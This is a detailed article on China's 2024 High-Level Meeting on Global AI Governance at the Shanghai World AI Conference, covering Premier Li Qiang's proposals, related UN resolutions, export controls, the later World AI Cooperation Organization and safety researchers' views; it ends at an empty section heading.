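# The 2024 High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance in Shanghai and Premier Li Qiang's opening speech

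## How a Shanghai trade fair became a diplomatic meeting

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is an annual trade fair and forum on artificial intelligence in Shanghai. In 2024 the Chinese government added a diplomatic programme and a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Premier Li Qiang opened the combined event on 4 July 2024. Li heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and ranks second to President Xi Jinping among Chinese officials. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), Li asked other governments to cooperate on innovation, include poorer countries in the development of AI and govern the technology jointly. The conference also issued a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance.

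### The fair before 2024

Shanghai held the first WAIC from 17 to 19 September 2018, under the theme "A New Era Empowered by Artificial Intelligence". More than 200 AI companies took part in its forums and exhibitions, and guests came from nearly 40 countries and regions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018). Xi already touched on governance in the letter, writing that AI raised new issues of law, security, employment and ethics, and that countries needed to explore them together.

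For the next five years the fair grew mainly as a business event. Yuan (2025), in *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange*, a promotional feature in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a 2019 edition twice the size of the first, with a debate between Alibaba founder Jack Ma and Elon Musk, and a largely online edition in 2020. By 2023 the exhibition covered 50,000 square metres and had more than 400 exhibitors. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) described that year's conference as a "technology leader, application showcase, industry accelerator, and governance council", listing governance last. The two plenary sessions dealt with technological innovation and industrial development. Forums on AI governance and the ethics of science were listed lower in the programme, among events on chips, robotics and the metaverse.

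### What changed in 2024

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Ministry of Education joined the hosts in 2024, when the event took its new title. Neither had been an organiser in 2018 or 2023. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a host in both earlier years, is not on the 2024 list.

| Host | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | – | – | yes |
| Ministry of Education | – | – | yes |
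| National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning) | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (internet regulator) | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | yes | yes | yes |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering | yes | yes | – |
| China Association for Science and Technology | – | yes | yes |
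| Shanghai Municipal Government | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Published counts of the 2024 hosts differ. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), a news report on the organisers' press conference of 20 June, reports that nine ministries and agencies were working with the city, which would make ten hosts, but names none of them. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024), from the same press conference, names eight national bodies plus the city. UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, published the same list on the opening day. The total is therefore nine including Shanghai, and the news report most likely counted the city twice.

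Writers give different closing dates for a similar reason. The forums ran from 4 to 6 July and the exhibition from 4 to 7 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Schedule for WAIC 2024* (2024). Writers who meant the conference gave the 6th, and those who meant the whole event gave the 7th.

For the 2024 edition, themed "Governing AI for Good and for All", the organisers also replaced the previous year's two plenary sessions with three main forums, on global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. The global governance forum was the new element. Sun Xiaobo, a director at the foreign ministry, told the June press conference that a representative of the science ministry would chair it and that government officials and heads of international organisations would use it to present their policies.

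The rest of the conference also gave more attention to safety and governance. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, counted 15 forums on these subjects among the 107 at WAIC 2024, up from 10 of 133 the year before (*AI Safety in China*, 2025). The share rose from about one in thirteen to one in seven, but the great majority of sessions were still about technology and business.

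Outside the opening ceremony and the governance forum, the fair carried on much as before. Its floor space grew only slightly, to 52,000 square metres, although the number of companies passed 500. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024) lists commercial results first: 24 industrial projects worth more than 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion) and an expected 15 billion yuan of procurement.

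Li's presence was the other novelty. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of the following year's conference, notes that no official of such high rank had attended before 2024. This is true in the sense that no serving premier had attended, but senior politicians had come to the first edition in 2018. Vice Premier Liu He spoke there, as Dai reported in *China urges AI elites to unite in ‘global village’* for the South China Morning Post. Li himself read out Xi's letter that year. He was then the conference's local patron, as Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, and a member of the Politburo, the party's leadership body of about two dozen people. As premier, he also promoted the 2024 conference abroad, inviting foreign experts to come to Shanghai in July when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January.

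The event kept its upgraded status and double title in 2025, when Li returned to open it and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

Chinese commentators gave the word "governance" a wider meaning than readers of Western debates on AI safety might expect. In *平衡发展与治理，构筑AI时代商业文明人文理念* ("Balancing development and governance"), a commentary in the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao, Zhang (2024) observed that the first six editions had centred on development and that 2024 was the first to carry the AI governance label openly. Zhang argued that the most urgent task of governance was to balance development, so that poorer countries would not fall behind through technological dependence or technology blockades. Zhang ranked the misuse of AI second and traced both problems to an excessive pursuit of profit. On this understanding,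 a trade fair and a governance meeting belong together because access to the technology is one of the things to govern.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

That understanding comes from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023, nine months before the meeting. The forum is a gathering for the countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a short statement of Chinese policy. No other government had to sign it, and it creates no obligations.

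The Initiative's leading principle is equality between states. Every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have the same right to develop and use AI, and developing countries should have a larger say in international rules. Zhang summarized this as equality of rights, opportunities and rules. Under other principles, suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, and states should not form exclusive groups or use technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold back others. The Initiative names no country, but the last point is plainly aimed at the United States, which had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

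China also proposed testing and assessing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping AI under human control at all times. It supported discussions within the United Nations about an international body to govern AI.

After the Shanghai conference, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily (2024) called the event "an important step to implement" the Initiative. The article is advocacy, and it also attacks "small yard, high fence", the phrase US officials use for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. Still, its description of the meeting's purpose is a fair guide to how the government wanted others to see the event. The article offers little evidence on whether the meeting put the principles into practice, beyond attendance figures and an expression of support from New York.

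### Two resolutions at the United Nations

On 1 July 2024, three days before Li's speech, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity building that China had proposed. Capacity building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Assembly, which includes all UN member states, adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States.

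In the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), member states resolve to close the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to AI and the ability to build and use it. They encourage richer countries to offer training, joint research, financing and technical assistance, and call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The resolution does not cover military uses.

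The wording leaves governments considerable discretion. Technology transfer is to happen "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology may decline. The only task with a deadline is a report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties of developing countries, due for the Assembly's eightieth session and funded from existing resources. Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as the latest round in a tug of war between Beijing and Washington, and called it non-binding and largely symbolic. The latter judgement is hard to dispute, and it helps explain why the United States signed, since it could endorse every paragraph and keep its export controls.

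The rivalry is less visible in the texts themselves. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly had adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development. The United States drafted it after talks with more than 120 countries, and it too passed without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) includes China among the 123 other co-sponsors, so the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions within four months.

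The two resolutions overlap heavily. The American one also commits members to bridging the AI divide, and the Chinese one reaffirms the American resolution by number, repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and calls for respect for human rights. They differ in emphasis. According to Concordia AI's summary, the American text from March includes measures on testing, evaluation and third-party reporting of misuse, while the Chinese text from July calls for technology sharing and training data in more languages. China's ambassador to the UN described the two as complementary and acknowledged a "positive role" by the United States.

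Chinese officials read somewhat more into the July resolution than it contains. People's Daily wrote that it "fully embodies the core principles" of the Global AI Governance Initiative. The resolution does not mention the Initiative, though its passages on equal opportunities and the business environment are close to it in spirit. The foreign ministry told reporters that the text supported a central role for the United Nations. The relevant paragraph gives the UN a central and coordinating role in "international development cooperation". The UN has long had that role, and it is much narrower than a central role in governing AI.

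### The stated purpose

The ministry made that remark on 2 July, at the briefing where it announced that Li would speak in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024* (2024) contains the most direct official statement of the meeting's purpose. Mao said that China stood for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making" in global AI governance, and sought broad agreement while fully respecting differences in countries' policies and practices. The conference was to provide a platform for international exchange on equal terms and help develop an "open, fair and effective governance mechanism". Asked about the American co-sponsorship of the UN resolution, Mao thanked the United States and said that China was ready for more bilateral and multilateral dialogue with it on AI.

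Mao's phrases on participation, consensus and respect for differences come almost unchanged from the Initiative, and Sun Xiaobo had also used them at the press conference in June. They are partly diplomatic boilerplate, but they have practical consequences. Wide participation favours a forum open to developing countries over a small club of states with advanced AI industries, and it set Shanghai apart from the invitation-only AI safety summits that Britain had started in November 2023. Decision by consensus lets any participating government block a rule it dislikes. Respect for differing policies protects every participant's domestic arrangements from outside correction, including China's controls on online content. A meeting on these terms can gather many governments and produce a text that few of them object to, but it is poorly suited to producing commitments that would oblige any of them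 to change what they do at home.

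## What Li Qiang proposed, and what came of each proposal

### The record of the speech

The Chinese government does not appear to have published a full transcript of Li's speech, though it did publish the address he gave nine days earlier at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian (Li, 2024, *李强在第十五届夏季达沃斯论坛开幕式上的致辞(全文)*). The main source for the Shanghai speech is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, a third-person summary that condenses each proposal into a heading and a sentence. A China Daily editorial, *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024), gives the Chinese wording, which matches the English readout almost clause for clause.

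Journalists quoted several lines that are missing from the readout. An AFP report in TRT World, *China calls for international AI cooperation* (2024), quoted Li as urging countries to adopt "more open mindsets" and saying of AI's risks that "No country can be an exception". The Turkish agency Anadolu, whose report ran in Yeni Şafak (2024), quoted him as calling the risks "our common challenges" and adding, "No country can stay out of it." The two "No country" lines are probably translations of the same Chinese sentence. Li seems to have meant that every country shares the problem and should help deal with it. The Express Tribune's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024) ran the same Anadolu text under a more alarming headline, that no country is safe.

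Anadolu also reported a figure of around 2.5 billion people "still offline", which measures lack of internet access rather than lack of access to AI. Li apparently used it to illustrate how little many developing countries had gained from AI.

The English versions differ on an important term in Li's second proposal, which was to close the 智能鸿沟. Anadolu translated this literally as "intelligence gap". The foreign ministry used "digital divide", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024). Cao (2024), in *China urges consensus on global AI governance*, used "AI development gap" for China Daily. A digital divide usually means unequal access to the internet, whereas the Chinese term refers to the AI divide. Officials soon distinguished the two in English. At a training workshop two months later, Vice Foreign Minister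 Ma Zhaoxu blamed both "the AI divide and the digital divide" for uneven development (Ma (2024), in *Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*).

### Innovation: free trade in equipment and data

Li first proposed that countries do research together, let data flow across borders, trade equipment freely and connect their infrastructure. He also proposed that they exchange researchers and jointly keep supply chains secure and stable. Li appealed to all countries, but only a few could do much to free trade in equipment. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that chip factories depend on. All three countries had restricted sales of this equipment to China by the end of 2023.

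The readout contains no deadline, no list of goods or types of data, and no forum for negotiation. It also contains no exception for national security. Governments usually cite security when they restrict this trade, so the proposal did nothing to resolve the main dispute.

The US Commerce Department had required licences for exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to meet the original limits and sell to Chinese customers. US officials argued that the chips could help China's armed forces develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and support human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. They also regarded Chinese technology as an espionage risk. In the spring of 2024 they revoked some licences for chip exports after Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company,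 unveiled a computer with Intel AI technology.

Li's first proposal implied an attack on technological barriers, since it would be odd to request free trade in equipment if nobody were restricting it. His speech is commonly described as such an attack, but the open attacks came from other people. The readout does not mention the United States or export controls, and neither do the lines that AFP and Anadolu quoted.

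One of them, Ma, used the conference's governance forum to oppose attempts to monopolise AI resources, dictate rules unilaterally and form exclusive alliances, according to Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024). A Xinhua commentary by Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* ("Towards a better intelligent future together"), condemned "small yard, high fence" policies, technological monopoly and unilateral sanctions, and repeated Li's list of joint research, data flows and free trade in equipment as the remedy. On 11 July the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called "decoupling" and "high fences" short-sighted and self-defeating, according to Global Times' *China advocates global collaboration on AI innovation, opposes 'decoupling' attempt* (2024). In these accounts, none of the speakers or writers accuses the United States by name.

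The free trade Li asked for has not come about. In the summer of 2026 the United States still restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Congress was considering a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would write tighter controls into law. The Commerce Department was aiming to replace an earlier rule on worldwide chip sales by the end of September. This account comes from Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observations by four analysts for the Asia Society, an American policy and cultural organisation. Graylin's Chinese contacts named export controls and US blacklists of Chinese companies as their main grievance, ahead of tariffs.

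Supporters and critics disagree about whether the controls work. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still trained their best models largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware, which they accessed through partners outside China. Supporters see the chip gap as the intended result. Critics reply that offshore training, large clusters of weaker chips and more efficient algorithms are the adaptations Washington wanted to prevent. Graylin thinks the controls do hinder Chinese companies, but that tightening them further would now achieve less and do more damage to trust and to American companies' revenue.

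Several Chinese developers added that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety testing. The argument is plausible but self-serving. Graylin also found that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, so it is doubtful that they would devote much of any extra computing power to it.

China's own practice falls short of Li's first proposal too. The Cyberspace Administration of China, one of the conference's hosts, must review transfers abroad of "important data" and of personal information on more than a million people. It relaxed its rules in March 2024, a step toward the data flows Li called for, but kept the review for the largest and most sensitive transfers. China had also required export licences since August 2023 for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

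More restrictions may follow. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models and semiconductor technology. Officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Either they did not yet know of the plan, officials disagreed about it, or it was narrower than the reports suggested. Kristy Loke, another of the four analysts, expects Beijing to prohibit clear misuse and sees little incentive for a blanket ban. Broad limits on model exports would be hard to reconcile with China's complaints about American limits on chips.

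### Inclusion: training, access and cheap services

In his second proposal, Li asked countries to create an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI and to help developing countries build capacity. He called for wider access to networks, computing power and data, and for AI services that are cheap and easy for small companies and ordinary people to use. Donors, companies that set prices and governments that restrict technology would have to act for this to happen. The readout includes no tasks for any of them and no funding amount.

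"Non-discriminatory" is also undefined. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to defining it at a UN meeting in September 2024, when he said that countries should "not erect walls, decouple or discriminate" and that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony (Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). On this reading, the term covers export controls as well as the neglect of poorer countries, and China is itself a victim of discrimination.

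China has followed up most visibly on training. In early September 2024, it and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai for participants from nearly 40 countries. Ma promised them expert lectures on AI trends, industrial uses and governance, followed by seminars, site visits and discussions with business leaders. The programme seems more like an introduction to the field and to China's AI industry than technical instruction.

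Later that month Wang announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It consists of ten actions in five areas: infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety. Wang introduced most of the actions by saying China "is ready to" cooperate, a phrase that commits the country to little. The only pledge with a number and a deadline was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

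A second workshop ran for six days in Beijing and again drew nearly 40 countries and regional organisations, according to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*. By then China had also set up a "group of friends" at the United Nations, an informal group of supportive governments that Wang had proposed. Zambia's ambassador was a co-chair. It is hard to establish from official accounts whether China held all ten events in time.

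Those accounts generally cover announcements better than results. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, by then the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, listed what China had done since announcing its Global AI Governance Initiative: the 2024 UN resolution, the action plan, a further initiative on using AI across the economy and the new World AI Cooperation Organization (Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*). Sun did not mention how many people China had trained or how much computing power it had supplied.

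The pledges of July 2026 are easier to measure. Xi promised cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Spread evenly over more than a hundred countries, that would be fewer than ten places per country each year, enough to train some officials and engineers but not to build up a national industry. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was meanwhile promoting a Global Fund for AI that would cover data and affordable computing power as well as skills, though this too was still a proposal.

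Cheap AI services have spread further, mainly through companies. Several Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adapt and run. One such model, DeepSeek-V3, attracted developers around the world after its release in late 2024 as a cheaper alternative to American systems. Laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that openness was mostly a commercial choice. Chinese users pay little for text services, so the companies increasingly depend on customers abroad. Loke gives politics more weight and argues that Beijing has made openness central to its AI strategy. If China restricts exports of its models, this part of Li's second proposal would suffer most.

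### Governance: from a "mechanism" to an organisation

Third, Li proposed that governments align their development strategies, rules and technical standards, agree on a governance framework with broad support, and set up an "international mechanism with universal participation". He said AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" and always conform to the interests and values of mankind. The readout leaves open whether the mechanism would belong to the United Nations, what it could decide and what would happen to a country that ignored it.

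Even the word "safe" is ambiguous, because the Chinese term, *anquan*, means both safety and security. In Chinese debates on AI, it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to systems escaping human control. Graylin reports that regulators in 2026 were still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a shift, with a growing network of Chinese institutes testing advanced models and studying catastrophic risks. These observations are compatible, since Graylin's concerns regulators and Triolo's mostly concerns researchers. They suggest that Beijing and a Western government could both endorse "safe and controllable" AI while having different dangers in mind.

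In September 2024 Wang called for such a mechanism "within the U.N. framework", but ten months later, at the 2025 Shanghai conference, Li proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma set out its goals the same day under three headings that repeat those of Li's 2024 speech almost word for word (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). WAICO is therefore supposed to carry out all three of Li's proposals, including the commercial one. Ma wanted it to connect "supply with demand" and remove barriers to trade. He also said it would complement the United Nations, which would remain the "main channel" for governing AI.

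Representatives of 29 countries, including China but no major Western democracy, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. That description does not make WAICO a UN agency. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

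Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that there were 38 founding members, that China had been the first to ratify, and that preparations were still under way, according to Xinhua's report on the briefing, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026).

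WAICO has a treaty, a seat and members, but it was not yet fully operating in November 2026, so Chinese statements that it already exists are somewhat premature. Official summaries do not explain how many ratifications the treaty needs to take effect, how members will vote, who will fund the organisation or whether any of its standards will bind them.

Outside observers disagree about WAICO's purpose. One view, which Graylin and colleagues call competitive, is that China wants to set technical standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding. On this view, the absence of Western democracies is deliberate. The other view is that WAICO's planned work on training, computing power and data closely matches the fund Guterres has proposed, so the two could be joined. Graylin considers the first view right about China's intentions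 and the second right about what the organisation would do. His judgement about what it would do rests on plans, since WAICO has no programme of work to examine.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The phrase describes the organisation's origin and is not much of an endorsement. Guterres also said that every nation needs a seat at the table. WAICO is open to new members, but 38 countries are only about a fifth of the UN's membership. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva ten days before the signing, was for all member states. It came closer to the "universal participation" Li had called for, although it was not based on a treaty.

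Graylin advises the United States to engage with WAICO, for example through observer status or technical work on standards for testing AI. Graylin argues that a boycott would leave China to shape AI assistance to developing countries. Engaging would require little of the United States but would also bring little immediate benefit, because WAICO is not yet operating.

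## Who came and what they did there

The founding members of WAICO are on public record, but it is much harder to find out which governments attended the 2024 meeting. The organisers published totals instead of names, and the totals cover different groups of people.

### The attendance figures

| Part of the event | Figure for 2024 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony | about 1,000 people | Chinese and foreign guests in the hall |
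| Ministerial roundtable | over 30 countries | Governments; international organisations also attended |
| Conference | over 1,300 people from more than 50 countries and regions | Prominent guests, Chinese and foreign |
| Exhibition | over 500 companies | Chinese and foreign exhibitors |
| Whole event | over 300,000 visits | Entries, so one person could count more than once |

The Shanghai Municipal Government reported more than 300,000 "visitors" by 2 pm on 6 July, nearly double the previous year's attendance. However, the overseas edition of People's Daily used the Chinese unit *renci*, which counts visits rather than people.

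The reported number of distinguished guests may also be unreliable. Before the opening, China Daily's *AI conference on global governance opens in Shanghai* (2024) reported that nine winners of the Turing Award, Fields Medal or Nobel Prize and 88 members of national academies were expected. Barchart's *Closure Ceremony of WAIC 2024* (2024), a press release from the event company Donghao Lansheng, gave the same numbers afterwards, so either all the expected guests came or the company reused its guest list.

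These figures don't show how international the event was. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary, describes WAIC before 2025 as "almost exclusively domestic" and reports a larger foreign presence in 2025. The official number of countries fell that year, to just over 40, according to *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), an account by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The two accounts are compatible because each country counts once, however many people it sends.

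### Foreign officials and the ministerial roundtable

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs named three foreign guests in its readout of the opening, none of whom could commit a national government. Luís Roberto Barroso was president of Brazil's Federal Supreme Court. Dilma Rousseff, a former president of Brazil, headed the New Development Bank, a Shanghai-based lender that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa set up. Gerd Müller, a former German development minister, was director general of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization.

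Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, also spoke at the opening and argued that leaving AI to market forces and scattered national efforts was too risky.

At a separate meeting for government representatives, "ministerial-level officials" from over 30 countries discussed the development, safety and governance of AI with heads of international organisations, according to a release on Barchart. The release does not name the countries or officials, and the organisers do not appear to have published a list. Official accounts of the event do not mention a delegation from the American or British government. Either government may still have sent someone, but the publicly named speakers from American and British institutions came from companies, universities and think tanks.

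The chair's identity is also uncertain. In June the organisers planned for a representative of the science ministry to chair the governance forum, which was probably the same meeting or included it. The most likely candidate is the minister, Yin Hejun, who spoke at the conference and chaired the ministerial meeting a year later.

Concordia AI reports that the roundtable discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety. In Chinese policy language, a bottom line is a minimum condition that nobody may breach. No public account specifies which ones the officials discussed or whether they agreed on any. The closest clue is Yin's remark, quoted by Xinhua, that there was a clear consensus that AI must always be subject to human oversight. Few governments would object to that principle, and it doesn't specify who should oversee AI or what should happen when they fail.

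According to the closing release, participants wanted to build an "open, fair, and effective governance mechanism". China's foreign ministry had used that phrase on 2 July, so it is better evidence of what China wanted from the meeting than of what the visitors thought.

China repeated the meeting in 2025. WIPO counted high-level representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations, and listed three topics that match Li's three proposals from the year before. Not every delegation leader was a minister; Cambodia's was an undersecretary of state at its industry and science ministry, according to *Cambodia Calls for Innovation and Human-Centric AI Governance at Shanghai Conference* (Nika, 2025). Concordia AI found no immediate output from the meeting and noted that the official summary emphasised closing the AI divide more than risk and controllability.

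Ma Zhaoxu used the 2025 meeting to invite countries to help prepare the proposed AI organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). On 18 July 2026, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin invited all countries to join it. Around 80 countries and international organisations attended the 2026 meeting, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). That is roughly twice the 2025 figure. The 2024 figure is not comparable because it counts only countries.

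The rank of the guests at the opening rose more clearly. In 2026 Xi gave the keynote himself, and Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) shows President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand and António Guterres among the speakers. Some leaders probably also travelled for the signing of the WAICO agreement the day before. Over three years the meeting had also become a place to recruit members for the new organisation.

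### Companies and deals

The best-documented foreign executive at the 2024 opening was Sassine Ghazi, head of Synopsys, an American company that makes chip-design software. Cao reported Ghazi as saying that companies must balance the pace of innovation with responsibility, and that the best way to do so was to "work together globally". Xinhua placed the remark directly after a claim that attendees had widely endorsed China's proposal for AI governance. In the remark, Ghazi supported international cooperation but did not endorse a specific Chinese proposal. Synopsys had a commercial interest in the subject, since American export controls covered some advanced chip-design software.

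Tesla, Microsoft and the French electrical company Schneider Electric registered for the event alongside Chinese companies such as Alibaba and SenseTime. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the American investment company Blackstone, spoke about using AI to analyse possible investments.

Chinese executives mostly wanted governance that would not slow them down. Zhang Wang, who chaired SenseTime's ethics committee, compared governance to a vehicle's steering wheel and brakes but added that it should adapt to innovation (China Daily, *AI conference points to China's large role*, 2024). Yan Junjie, founder of the model developer MiniMax, said that complying with rules such as copyright mattered more as the industry gained users (Zhu, *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, 2024). At a forum that Tsinghua University held on 4 July, Huawei's Liu Jiaqi described governance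 as a safeguard for faster development. At the same forum, Gu Dengchen of Alibaba was more critical of the debate itself, saying that many governance frameworks were still only concepts and that people should concentrate on shared technical problems, above all how to align large models with human intentions. *Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, records both speeches.

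The 24 industrial projects that partners signed at the fair averaged about 1.7 billion yuan each. The key contracts covered large models, robots and other physical AI systems, and computing infrastructure. The Shanghai Municipal Government also expected procurement from 132 groups of buyers, which had made 126 requests. The project values date from signing and the procurement figure is a forecast, so neither shows how much anyone later spent. The announcement does not name the investors, so the projects' total value does not measure foreign confidence in China's AI industry.

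At one of the fair's forums, organisers released governance guidelines for humanoid robots, with 30 rules on safety and human rights. The exhibition included 18 humanoid robots.

### UNIDO's manufacturing centre

At the opening, Müller and China's industry minister, Jin Zhuanglong, launched a centre of excellence in Shanghai for UNIDO's Global Alliance on AI for Industry and Manufacturing. UNIDO was to set up the centre with Jin's ministry and the city government. The agency had founded the alliance at WAIC a year earlier, though some press reports treated it as new.

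Müller argued for the centre by saying that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI was widening. He said the centre would let developing countries benefit from "best practices in AI and from manufacturing in China" (China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024)). This fits Li's second proposal well. The centre also gives Chinese manufacturers a UN-backed place to show their products, which need not be bad for developing countries if they can compare those products with other suppliers'.

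There is little public evidence of what the centre has done since. In its review of 2024, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission wrote that the city was speeding up the centre's construction, which suggests the launch announced a plan rather than a working institution. Judging the centre would require figures on the countries it has helped, the factories that have adopted its methods or the money it has received.

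### What the safety researchers argued

About one forum in seven at WAIC 2024 dealt with safety and governance, and some of the same ideas came up in the opening plenary. In his speech there, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed what he called the "AI-45° law". Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe it in detail in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both clever and trustworthy"), a report in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News.

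Zhou showed a chart with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Capability was growing exponentially, while safety work consisted of scattered measures that developers added afterwards, such as guardrails and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhou argued that the two should advance along a 45-degree line in the long run. Development could leave the line for a while, but staying below it would be dangerous and staying above it would hold back technology and industry.

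Zhou's laboratory was exploring a three-stage route. In the first stage, developers train models to follow human preferences. In the second, they intervene in a system to find out what causes its behaviour. In the third, the system can examine the effects and risks of its own actions. Zhou thought current technology was mostly at the first stage.

The rule is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, and the angle of a line on a chart depends on the scales one chooses. It works better as an argument about priorities. Zhou said that only 1 percent of investment went to safety. The laboratory followed up on the rule. By July 2025, according to Concordia AI, it had published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, and had tested 18 large models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

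Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, wanted something stricter. He objected to patching problems one at a time and called for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as people across most tasks, to be provably safe, with mathematical guarantees on its behaviour. Under his proposal, people would use a large model only through a "white box", a component whose workings they can inspect and whose safety they can prove.

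A proof of this kind is only as good as its definition of safety, and human interests are difficult to express mathematically. The Shanghai laboratory's later formal verification project had the narrower aim of checking code that AI agents write. Yao was still making the case in July 2025, when he told Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

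In a main-stage discussion among Turing Award winners, Yao named three kinds of risk: larger versions of existing internet problems, social upheaval such as unemployment, and threats to human existence. He said that scientists cared most about the first and third. Raj Reddy replied that researchers should instead concentrate on making every person at least ten times as productive.

### The forum of 5 July

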